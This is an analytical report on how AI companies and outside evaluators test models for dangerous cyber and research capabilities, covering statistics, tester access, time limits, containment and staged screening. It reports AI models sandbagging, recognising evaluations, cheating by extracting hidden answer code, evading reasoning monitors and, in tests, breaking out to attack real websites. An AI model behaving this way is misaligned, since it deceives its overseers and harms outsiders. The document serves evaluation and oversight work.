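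Stopping early is risky when success is rare, because the next run might have been the first success. So if the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. The method also assumes that the tasks in a group are interchangeable and come in random order. If the easy ones come first, stopping early will make the model look more capable than it is.

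Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which paired each of three kinds of score (pass or fail, a 0-to-10 rating and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions and ten runs per question. Pilditch ran every test to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at that point differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

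Much of the saving probably comes from starting with a generous plan. With the values of *B* and *W* from the first example, 200 existing questions with ten runs each give a standard error of 0.029, compared with 0.033 for one run each. A team could therefore skip 90% of the runs without any special tool and lose little precision. Pilditch acknowledges that leaner plans leave less to save, but AISI's *Optimal stopping* argues that cutting even a few runs is worthwhile when each is long and expensive. This is reasonable, but none of the nine settings involved agents, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

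For the continuous scores, the tool would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs, before giving the model all 200 questions. This hardly matters for an average, but it could matter a great deal if one of the omitted tasks was the only one that revealed a dangerous ability. These tests did not trigger the tool's safeguard for rare success, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked the safeguard separately.

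The intervals may also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch says the target width guarantees precision, not accuracy. A company near its threshold should therefore keep a wider margin than the reported interval suggests.

Optstop's main rule would save little in the insider test, because even 100 independent attempts at a 10% success rate leave a 97% interval about 13 points wide, well above the 5-point target. AISI recommends trying the tool first on completed evaluations, then having it report what it would have saved during a full run, and only then allowing it to stop a test. The second step would show the company whether the tool helps with agents before the company relies on results from a test that was stopped early.

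### What can a finite number of tests prove?

All these methods estimate averages. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that testers can often establish an average with few tests but generally cannot establish near-perfect performance.

Their positive result concerns a model's average performance in several environments, such as different kinds of waterworks. If the environments have nothing in common, the tester has to test each one separately, and 100 environments take about 100 times as many tests as one. If they overlap, a tester can draw tasks from a shared pool and reuse each result for several environments, giving more weight to tasks that are common in the environment in question. To estimate every average to within *ε*, with a probability of at most *δ* that any estimate is further off, the number of tests grows in proportion to:

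(1 + *V*) × log(*k*/*δ*) / *ε*²

Here *k* is the number of environments, and *V* measures how far they differ from the best shared pool. For 100 environments with a *V* of 1, sampling from the shared pool takes roughly one-fiftieth as many tests as sampling each environment separately, ignoring constant factors. To get this saving, a company must know how common each task is in each environment, which it rarely does. Wu and colleagues prove that for many natural test plans, the number of tests must depend on *V*.

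The negative result concerns rules that a model should follow in every case, such as always adding two numbers correctly. Suppose there are 2^*b* possible inputs, and the tester wants to know how many the model gets wrong, to within *M*. Wu and colleagues compare a model that makes no errors with one that makes 2*M* + 1 errors, all in one block at a random place among the inputs. Until a test lands in the block, the two models behave identically. They prove that no tester who can only query the model will succeed with a probability of at least two-thirds for every model if:

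number of tests × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*b* − 2)

With 40-bit inputs, there are about 1.1 trillion possible cases, and even 137 million tests could not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with 2,001 errors. If 137 million random tests all pass, the error rate is below about 22 in a billion by the 3/*n* rule. A model with 2,001 errors has an error rate of only about 2 in a billion, so passing every test would show that errors are rare but would not rule them out.

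In the insider test, the company can therefore estimate how often attacks succeed on networks like the ones it sampled. But testing alone cannot prove that no possible prompt would produce a successful attack. This supports Barnett and Thiergart's argument that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on capability, though only for worst cases and not for averages.

Wu and colleagues prove the negative result for simple logical circuits above a modest size. They expect a similar result for neural networks but have not proved it. They also show that the limit can disappear when testers know enough about the kind of system they are testing. In one family of functions, every incorrect member is wrong on exactly half of inputs, so ten random tests would miss the error less than one time in a thousand.

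## What do limits on access, time and security do to the result?

Wu and colleagues' proof about near-perfect performance applies to testers who can only query the model, which is true of many outside testers. In the insider case, the company has the model on its own servers and can inspect any part of it. If it hires an outside firm to repeat the test, it has to decide how much access to give the firm, what to tell it about the model and how long to wait. Charnock and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions, called model access, model information and evaluation time frame. More of one can only partly make up for less of another.

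### What each level of access adds

| Access | What the tester can do | Errors it reduces | What the developer risks or pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product once it is on sale | None in time for the release decision | Almost nothing |
| Black-box | Send queries and read replies. The developer may also offer a version without refusals, the model's written reasoning, a switch for the safety filters, and versions saved during training | Mistaking a refusal or a filter for inability | Misuse of the unguarded version, and staff time to set up and supervise accounts |
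| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on the tester's own examples, read the probability of each token and see some internal activity | Weak elicitation, and noise from sampling | Clues to the model's size and design, and leaks of methods for getting around safeguards |
| White-box | Also read and change all internal activity, and fine-tune towards any goal the tester can define | Missing hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance | The highest risk that someone copies the model, and the closest supervision |

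More access to a model can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, but a black-box tester sees only the token it picks. Suppose an attack needs one particular five-token command, and the model gives the five tokens probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The chance of writing the whole command is the product, 1 in 10,000. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate this from a single pass through the model, while one who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

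For short questions, reading the probabilities also removes the variance between runs, *W* in the earlier formula. With *B* at 0.16, *W* at 0.06 and one run on each of 50 questions, the standard error falls from 0.066 to 0.057. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't give testers more time could give them access to the probabilities instead, since they would then need fewer samples. This access helps much less with the insider attack as a whole, because too many different token sequences would wipe the server for anyone to add up their probabilities.

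Fine-tuning a model on the tester's own examples gives a more reliable estimate of the most it can do. White-box access can reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which it exposed harmful behaviour that queries had missed, but those studies used models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for the leading closed models was still an extrapolation from open ones.

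They combine the dimensions into three access levels. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a large jump in capability. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release that depends on the result. They argue that developers could offer level 2 today without much risk. Under their scheme, the insider test might call for level 3, though level 1 already includes the two things the outside firm needs most.

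### Refusals and reasoning

The outside firm needs a version of the model that does not refuse, and it needs to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Both can matter more to a capability test than the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Having the weights does not by itself change whether the model completes the test's tasks. The firm would first have to use them to train the refusals away, which could take most of a short testing period.

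In one Cybench run, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%. That score corresponds to 11 successes, so the model seems to have succeeded on every attempt it did not refuse, though those challenges may have been easier than the rest. A tester who had the model's weights but ran it unchanged and counted solved challenges would also have got about 9.4%.

If the developer can't supply a version of the model without refusals, the firm can read the chain of thought to separate refusals from other failures. Suppose 3 of 100 attempts wipe the server, an apparent success rate of 3%. If the reasoning shows that the model decided not to help in 88 of the other attempts, it succeeded in 3 of the 12 it really tried, or 25%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 57%. That interval is too wide to tell whether the model is above or below the 10% threshold, but the firm now knows that 3% does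 not measure the model's ability. The reasoning might also show that the model had the right plan but failed because the scaffold cut off a long file.

"Black-box" access can mean an ordinary customer account, or a version of the model without safeguards whose reasoning the evaluator can read. Results from the second deserve far more trust, but neither kind of access reveals much about how the developer built the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards for a real cyberattack, but developers do provide such versions to testers they trust. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Access to the weights matters more if the developer plans to publish them.

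### When the model recognises the test

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would first have to work out that it was being tested, and tests are difficult to disguise. AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

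If a model might be sandbagging, even repeated failures are limited evidence that it lacks a capability. Take the earlier prior of 30% and suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model hides its ability. Even with otherwise perfect elicitation, *β* is at least 10%, and a model that fails still has about a 4% probability of being capable. With the earlier *β* of 20% for unintentional failures, the total *β* rises to 28% and the probability to about 11%. More attempts don't lower the 10%, because a model that is hiding its ability would fail those too.

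Different kinds of access give different chances of noticing:

- The chain of thought sometimes contains a plan to fail, though a model can hide its ability without writing the plan down.
- With versions saved during training, the tester can look for an ability that suddenly disappears from one version to the next.
- With fine-tuning, the tester can train the model on a few correct solutions and see whether its score on other tasks jumps. A large jump after very little training suggests that the model already had the skill, although the training may have taught it.
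- With access to internal activity, the tester can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception or withheld knowledge.

AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game". None of these checks can prove that a model is trying its best, so a firm that finds no sign of sandbagging can lower its 10% estimate but should not set it to zero.

### What the developer tells the testers

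Charnock and colleagues divide model information into training data, the settings in which customers will use the model, the developer's own evaluations, and its safeguards. For the insider test, the most useful item might be the best score the developer's own staff achieved. If they reached 25% and the outside firm gets 7%, the firm knows its scaffold is poor. Information about the training data helps the firm avoid overestimating the model, which may look more able than it is if it was trained on similar networks.

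The simplest form of disclosure is a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing to a competitor, but readers have to take the company's word for it. Full internal reports and transcripts would let the outside evaluator check the claim, but they might also reveal ways around the safeguards, and an evaluator with only a few days would not have time to read them.

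### How long do outside testers get?

AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for safety risks, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. External testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. As Charnock and colleagues read it, the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires much longer. They say companies that sign it must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which means at least 20 business days for most risks and testing methods, but they accept that others may read the Code differently.

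Their level 3 requires more than 20 business days, but they found no company that had given outside testers that long. Even level 1, the minimum under their reading of the Code, requires at least four times as long as the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. They could only use public information, so some private arrangements may have been longer. OpenAI has since agreed to outside assessments lasting six weeks and four months, but these do not mainly test capabilities.

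In five days, two people could finish setup and elicitation for the insider test but would have no time to read the transcripts. By the earlier estimates, setup and elicitation would take all 80 of their working hours, and reading the transcripts would take another 50.

When time is short, the firm gives up new tasks first, because each network takes a working week to build. It has to use networks it already owns, even if they fit the threat badly. It gives up reruns next. More staff could read the transcripts faster, but they can't fix a bug before someone has found it, or check the fix before the new runs finish. If each round of running, reading and fixing takes two days, and setup and reporting take a day each, a five-day test has time for one round and a 20-day test has time for nine.

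Uncorrected bugs and a hasty scaffold make the model look less able than it is. If nobody reads the transcripts, the model can look more able than it is, because runs in which it cheated are counted as successes. AISI reports that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A rushed score could therefore be too low or too high, and the firm could not tell which.

AI agents can do some of the reading, with some loss of quality. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A capability test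 has a different aim from an incident investigation, but an outside firm that delegates its reading would run the same risk.

A longer period, however, takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the firm's results no longer describe the product. The firm could spend most of the period testing an early version, then repeat the test with the final version on a few networks chosen in advance.

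### Realism against containment

Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic and may hide some of the model's capabilities, but an agent with internet access can reach people who never agreed to take part. AISI and others have reported that during 2026, AI agents in several organisations' cyber tests acted against real people, companies or websites.

In the earlier example, with a prior of 10%, each ten-point increase in the share of dangerous models caught was worth 0.92. As a rough guide, a live connection that provides that increase is worth having only if it adds less than a 0.92% chance of an accident with a loss of 100. The company should count harm to outsiders in full, even if it would never have to pay for it.

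The incidents also slowed testing and sometimes stopped it. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, briefly stopped its internal ones, and announced on August 31 that external testing had resumed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI let some training and evaluation of its Astra models continue but kept many other jobs on hold until it had moved them to more secure environments.

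AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, 2026, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

Such delays can change whether a test is worth running. In the earlier example, the test that catches 95% of dangerous models was worth $2.91 million after a three-week delay. If the team needed another three weeks to secure the environment, its value would fall to slightly below zero.

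Monitoring also changes what a score means. Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose 7 of the company's 100 attempts wipe the server and the monitor stops another 9. The success rate without the monitor could have been anywhere from 7%, if all 9 had failed, to 16%, if all had succeeded, so the company can't tell whether it would have reached the 10% threshold. Counting the stopped attempts as failures could understate the model's capability, because the most aggressive attempts may also be the most capable. To rule out the capability, the company should count them as successes or continue them in a more isolated environment.

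### Simulated networks and harmless stand-ins

A team can give up some realism in exchange for safety in several ways.

| Setting | What stays realistic | What is missing | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Search, downloads and real services | Little, though the web changes between tests | Anyone online |
| Approved sites or saved copies | Documentation and common tools | Anything the designers did not think to include | Few people, if the filter works |
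| Isolated simulated network | The steps of the attack | Real staff, and many of the oddities of a real network | Nobody, if the isolation works |
| Harmless goal on a real network | The network, its alarms and its staff | The final, damaging step | The network's owner and users |

Simulated networks have become much harder to break into. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Astra models found unintended routes, so a simulation can test more than whether an agent finds a route its designers planted.

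Even so, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into well-defended organisations or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test could therefore be harder in some ways than attacking a poorly protected waterworks, even if it is easier in others, so its score would not give an upper limit on what AI could do there.

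A harmless stand-in task avoids some of that uncertainty by keeping the real network, alarms and staff but changing the goal. With the owner's consent, the company could ask the agent to reach a server and leave an empty file there. The company would have to assume that an agent able to write the file could also wipe the server, which is usually a small step once the agent has the necessary permissions. An agent that goes beyond its instructions could still damage the network, so this design needs close supervision and a way to cut the connection immediately.

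A simulation has to be isolated too. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration connected one of Irregular's test environments to the public internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model then broke into. Irregular paused the evaluations. Choosing names that nobody could register would have prevented the confusion, but blocking all outgoing traffic is safer because it does not require anyone to foresee the particular mistake.

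### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that outsiders will leak secrets, and that evaluators who work for several companies will carry knowledge between them. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions the same fear about evaluators who work on a company's premises. Wider access also takes up staff time, since someone has to create accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors.

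Many of the security risks are familiar. Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora* describes a report in which the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, warns that every new route to a model is a new opportunity for theft or espionage. The report lists stolen passwords, access that nobody cancels and users with more privileges than they need among the largest risks.

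Charnock and colleagues recommend controls that other industries already use. Testers can work through an interface that offers some grey-box or white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each tester did, and one employee can handle all communication with testers. Secure enclaves, which let people run computations on data they can't see, might eventually allow deeper access. For now, they require all parties to be online at the same time, and such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations.

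Charnock and colleagues conclude that these measures can probably manage the risks. Their conclusion is plausible for grey-box access, but it relies mainly on comparisons with other industries, few of which hold anything as valuable and as easy to copy as a model's weights.

Evaluators can also work on site. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they used company devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. In return, they agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and they could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

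Governments can also restrict access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI also did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, and AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

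Britain's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by October 12, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The interruption still matters for evaluators who compare models, because they need a result for the earlier one. It could also deprive a decision maker of expertise that private testers lack, since AISI says that state bodies can use national security knowledge in their tests.

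### Have the companies kept their September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

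Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot block METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it left out and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

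Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not, for example, own shares in Anthropic or receive funding from it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. If both reports are right, the rule cannot apply to every evaluator.

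OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. On November 16, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the groups will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the assessment. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks.

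This is much more access than an ordinary outside tester gets, but well short of what an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

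For capability evaluations, the scope of the assessments matters more than the missing messages. The first assessments at OpenAI focus on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models do what people intend. The commentator thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A firm that wanted to run the insider test on an unreleased OpenAI model would still have to negotiate its own access.

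The tester would also need the right to publish. Suppose the public knows that half of all models undergo the 95% test from the earlier example, and that the company publishes every all-clear but blocks every alarm. When readers hear nothing, they cannot tell whether the company skipped the test or suppressed an alarm, so the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to only about 16%. If the tester could publish without permission, an alarm would raise that chance to 51%.

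## In what order should tests be run, and when should testing stop?

A developer that trains many models cannot spend weeks testing each one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon. The 1,000 or so runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them, repair tasks and have people review suspected cheating. In September 2026, its tracker still had no result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

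Staged testing saves effort by giving every model a cheap screen and reserving the expensive tests for models that the screen cannot clear.

### From the cheapest test to the most realistic

In the Frontier Model Forum's sequence of three assessments, a developer starts with a relative assessment, moves to a bottleneck assessment if the comparison cannot rule out the risk, and runs a threat simulation only if no bottleneck remains. The simulation also helps the developer judge whether its planned safeguards would be adequate.

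Developers do not always follow this order strictly and may run several types of test at once. The Forum suggests running the most expensive simulations periodically rather than before every release, to measure the general level of risk.

METR relied on an earlier result when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had concluded from its evaluation of GPT-5 that slightly improved versions of such models were unlikely to be dangerous, either by automating AI research or by spreading on their own, so it only had to show that the new model was a small improvement. METR found no risky change in the model's tools, design or training, and the model's estimated time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend.

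A cheap first test is safe only if it would almost certainly flag any model that could do the real job. The next test must also be ready in time, or the company must be willing to hold the model back while it builds one.

### What does a screen save?

In the earlier example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100, and applying safeguards causes a loss of 8. The strong test catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Giving it to every model left an expected loss of 1.98 per model.

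Now the company adds a screen that catches 98% of dangerous models but clears only half of the safe ones. It releases any model that the screen clears, and gives the rest the strong test. If the two tests make their errors independently, the figures are:

| Stage | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 90% |
| Flagged by the screen | 10% × 98% = 9.8% | 90% × 50% = 45% |
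| Also flagged by the strong test | 9.8% × 95% = 9.31% | 45% × 10% = 4.5% |
| Released without safeguards | 0.69% | 85.5% |

The company needs the strong test in 54.8% of cases (9.8% + 45%). It adds safeguards in 13.81% of cases, for an expected loss of 13.81% × 8 = 1.10. It misses a dangerous model in 0.69% of cases, for an expected loss of 0.69% × 100 = 0.69. The total expected loss is 1.79.

The two-stage design is slightly better than using the strong test on every model. It misses more dangerous models, which adds 0.19 to the loss, but it halves the number of false alarms, which reduces the loss from safeguards by 0.38.

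The saving in time is larger. In the earlier example, the strong test cost $0.11 million and delayed the release by three weeks, at $1 million a week. If the screen takes one working day and costs almost nothing to run, the two-stage design has a net value of about $4.3 million, compared with $2.91 million for the strong test alone and $3.61 million for the quick test that catches 70% of dangerous models.

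The company loses nothing by skipping the strong test on models that the screen has cleared. Only 0.4% of those models are dangerous, and an alarm from the strong test would raise a model's chance of being dangerous to 4%, below the 8% at which safeguards become worthwhile.

### Why a screen should favour catching over clearing

If the screen flags a safe model, the strong test will probably clear it. If the screen clears a dangerous model, nobody checks again.

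In this example, raising the share of dangerous models that the screen catches by one percentage point lowers the expected loss by 0.087, while raising the share of safe models it clears by one point lowers the loss by only 0.007. If the two rates were reversed, so that the screen caught 50% of dangerous models and cleared 98% of safe ones, it would send only 7% of models to the strong test, but the expected loss would be 5.64.

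The company can raise the catch rate by making the screen easier to pass or flagging models at a lower score. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test.

The preference for a screen that misses few dangerous models has limits when the strong test is expensive. A screen that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones would have a net value of about $4.4 million, slightly more than the first screen, because only 12.5% of models would face the three-week delay. But the company would release a dangerous model without protections in 2.4% of cases, up from 0.69%. The company would benefit from fewer delays, while much of the extra harm could fall on other people.

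A catch rate of 98% is also very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would have to run the screen on about 150 different models known to be dangerous, with no misses, to be confident that the screen misses no more than 2% of dangerous models. No company has that many, so the company has to estimate the catch rate partly by judgement.

### What if both tests miss the same models?

The calculation assumes that dangerous models missed by one test are no more likely than other dangerous models to be missed by the second. Suppose instead that 10% of dangerous models recognise both tests and fail on purpose, and that the stated catch rates apply only to the other 90%.

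These hidden models make up 1% of all models, and neither test catches them. The two-stage design also misses other dangerous models, which make up 0.62% of all models. Missed models therefore add 1.62 to the expected loss and safeguards add 1.03, so the total rises from 1.79 to 2.65. Using the strong test on every model would not help, because its expected loss would rise to 2.85.

A shared blind spot also makes a second all-clear much less informative:

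| Chance that the model is dangerous | Independent errors | 10% of dangerous models fool both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% | 10% |
| After the screen clears it | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| After the strong test clears it too | 0.02% | 2.4% |

A company that wrongly assumed independence would think the model about 100 times safer than it is.

False alarms can overlap too. If the screen also flags every safe model that the strong test wrongly flags, it removes no false alarms. If the two tests' misses are independent, the expected loss is then 2.15, higher than for the strong test alone. The screen could still be worthwhile for the time it saves.

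Findings about recent models make a shared blind spot plausible. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Its scores on high-level biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries that it may have underperformed on purpose, though a small drop is weak evidence of that.

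A poor scaffold shared by both tests could cause the same problem without deception. The company can reduce this risk by having different people build the two tests with different scaffolds. It can also train a model to carry out the attack and then hide that ability, and check whether either test detects it. The Frontier Model Forum advises that an unexpectedly low score may warrant closer testing because it can indicate a faulty setup or deliberate underperformance.

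### When to test, and when to test again

The Frontier Model Forum says developers may exempt a model from even the first assessment if it was trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless it is specialised in a risky field. A small model trained mainly on biological sequences, for example, might still need testing. Developers look more closely at planned flagship models, major improvements in design or algorithms, and models that handle new kinds of input.

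The right time to test depends on the threat. An insider at a waterworks can use the model only after its release, so the AI company can wait until near the end of development to test whether the model would help such a person cause harm. It should test earlier for abilities that could cause harm inside the company, such as acting without permission or deceiving evaluators. It should also test early for abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole the model during training.

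During training, developers can track benchmark scores and perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text. A sudden improvement on technical material can show that a fuller test is needed, but neither measure reliably predicts what the model will be able to do in the real world. Developers also cannot yet reliably use a test of an early version to clear the final one, so they need to allow for improvement between the two.

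A company should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. The trigger might be a certain rise in benchmark scores, a fixed period since the last full test, a new ability such as operating a computer, or a better scaffold that outsiders develop after the release.

If the threshold is a time horizon and progress follows a steady trend, the company can estimate how long it has before new models reach the threshold:

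months left = *d* × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Here *d* is the horizon's doubling time in months. For leading models, the recent trend is 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer whose best model has a 10-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour threshold in about seven months. If the confidence interval for the current model extends to 20 hours, the developer may have less than four months. It should schedule the next full test based on the shorter estimate, and start building that test even sooner if building it will take more than four months.

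### When a test no longer separates models

A test can remain valid but become useless for a decision. If a test catches every dangerous model and clears a share *c* of safe ones, its value in the running example is:

8 − 8 × [10% + 90% × (1 − *c*)] = 7.2*c*

As models improve, more of the safe ones exceed the test's limit, so the share of safe models it clears, *c*, falls. A test that costs $0.11 million and causes a three-week delay is worth running only if it clears at least 43% of safe models. If it clears fewer, the company should add safeguards without running the test.

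No leading model would now stay under the one-hour limit in METR's 2024 protocol, so testing one against that limit has no value for a decision about the model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calculates this horizon differently from the one in the 2024 protocol, but the gap is far too large for the change in method to explain.

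METR could not measure the model's limit because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long. If a model solves three of five such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even if it solves all five, the rate could be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence. The suite began with far more easy tasks than hard ones. According to Transformer, 66 of the 170 tasks in the first version took a person no more than 30 seconds.

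Results on the suite are also weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports in a note on the limits of time horizons that horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. An evaluator therefore cannot use the software horizon to rule an ability in or out in a very different field.

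In June 2026, cheating made even the software figure impossible to pin down. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
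|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models.

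METR had in effect gone back to comparing the new model with existing ones. This was reasonable, but the argument works only while the existing models are acceptable. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a developer could approve each one and still eventually cross the threshold. Readers also had to rely partly on OpenAI, which supplied the other scores and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

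### Can harder tests keep up?

The most direct remedy is to add harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

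At that pace, a new suite becomes outdated quickly. Suppose it takes six months to build and should then last a year. Models' horizons would double five times in those 18 months, so the longest tasks would have to be 32 times as long as those that models can do today. Starting from 40-hour tasks, that is 1,280 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. At $100 an hour, a single human attempt would cost $128,000. METR already relies mostly on estimates of human times for the new suite.

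Tasks that require judgement may stay informative for longer. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are informative because they show something current models cannot do, at least with METR's elicitation. But there are few such tasks, people have to grade the designs, and models are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

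### What can evidence from actual use show?

Evaluators can also study how a developer's own staff use its models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but said this figure was very uncertain.

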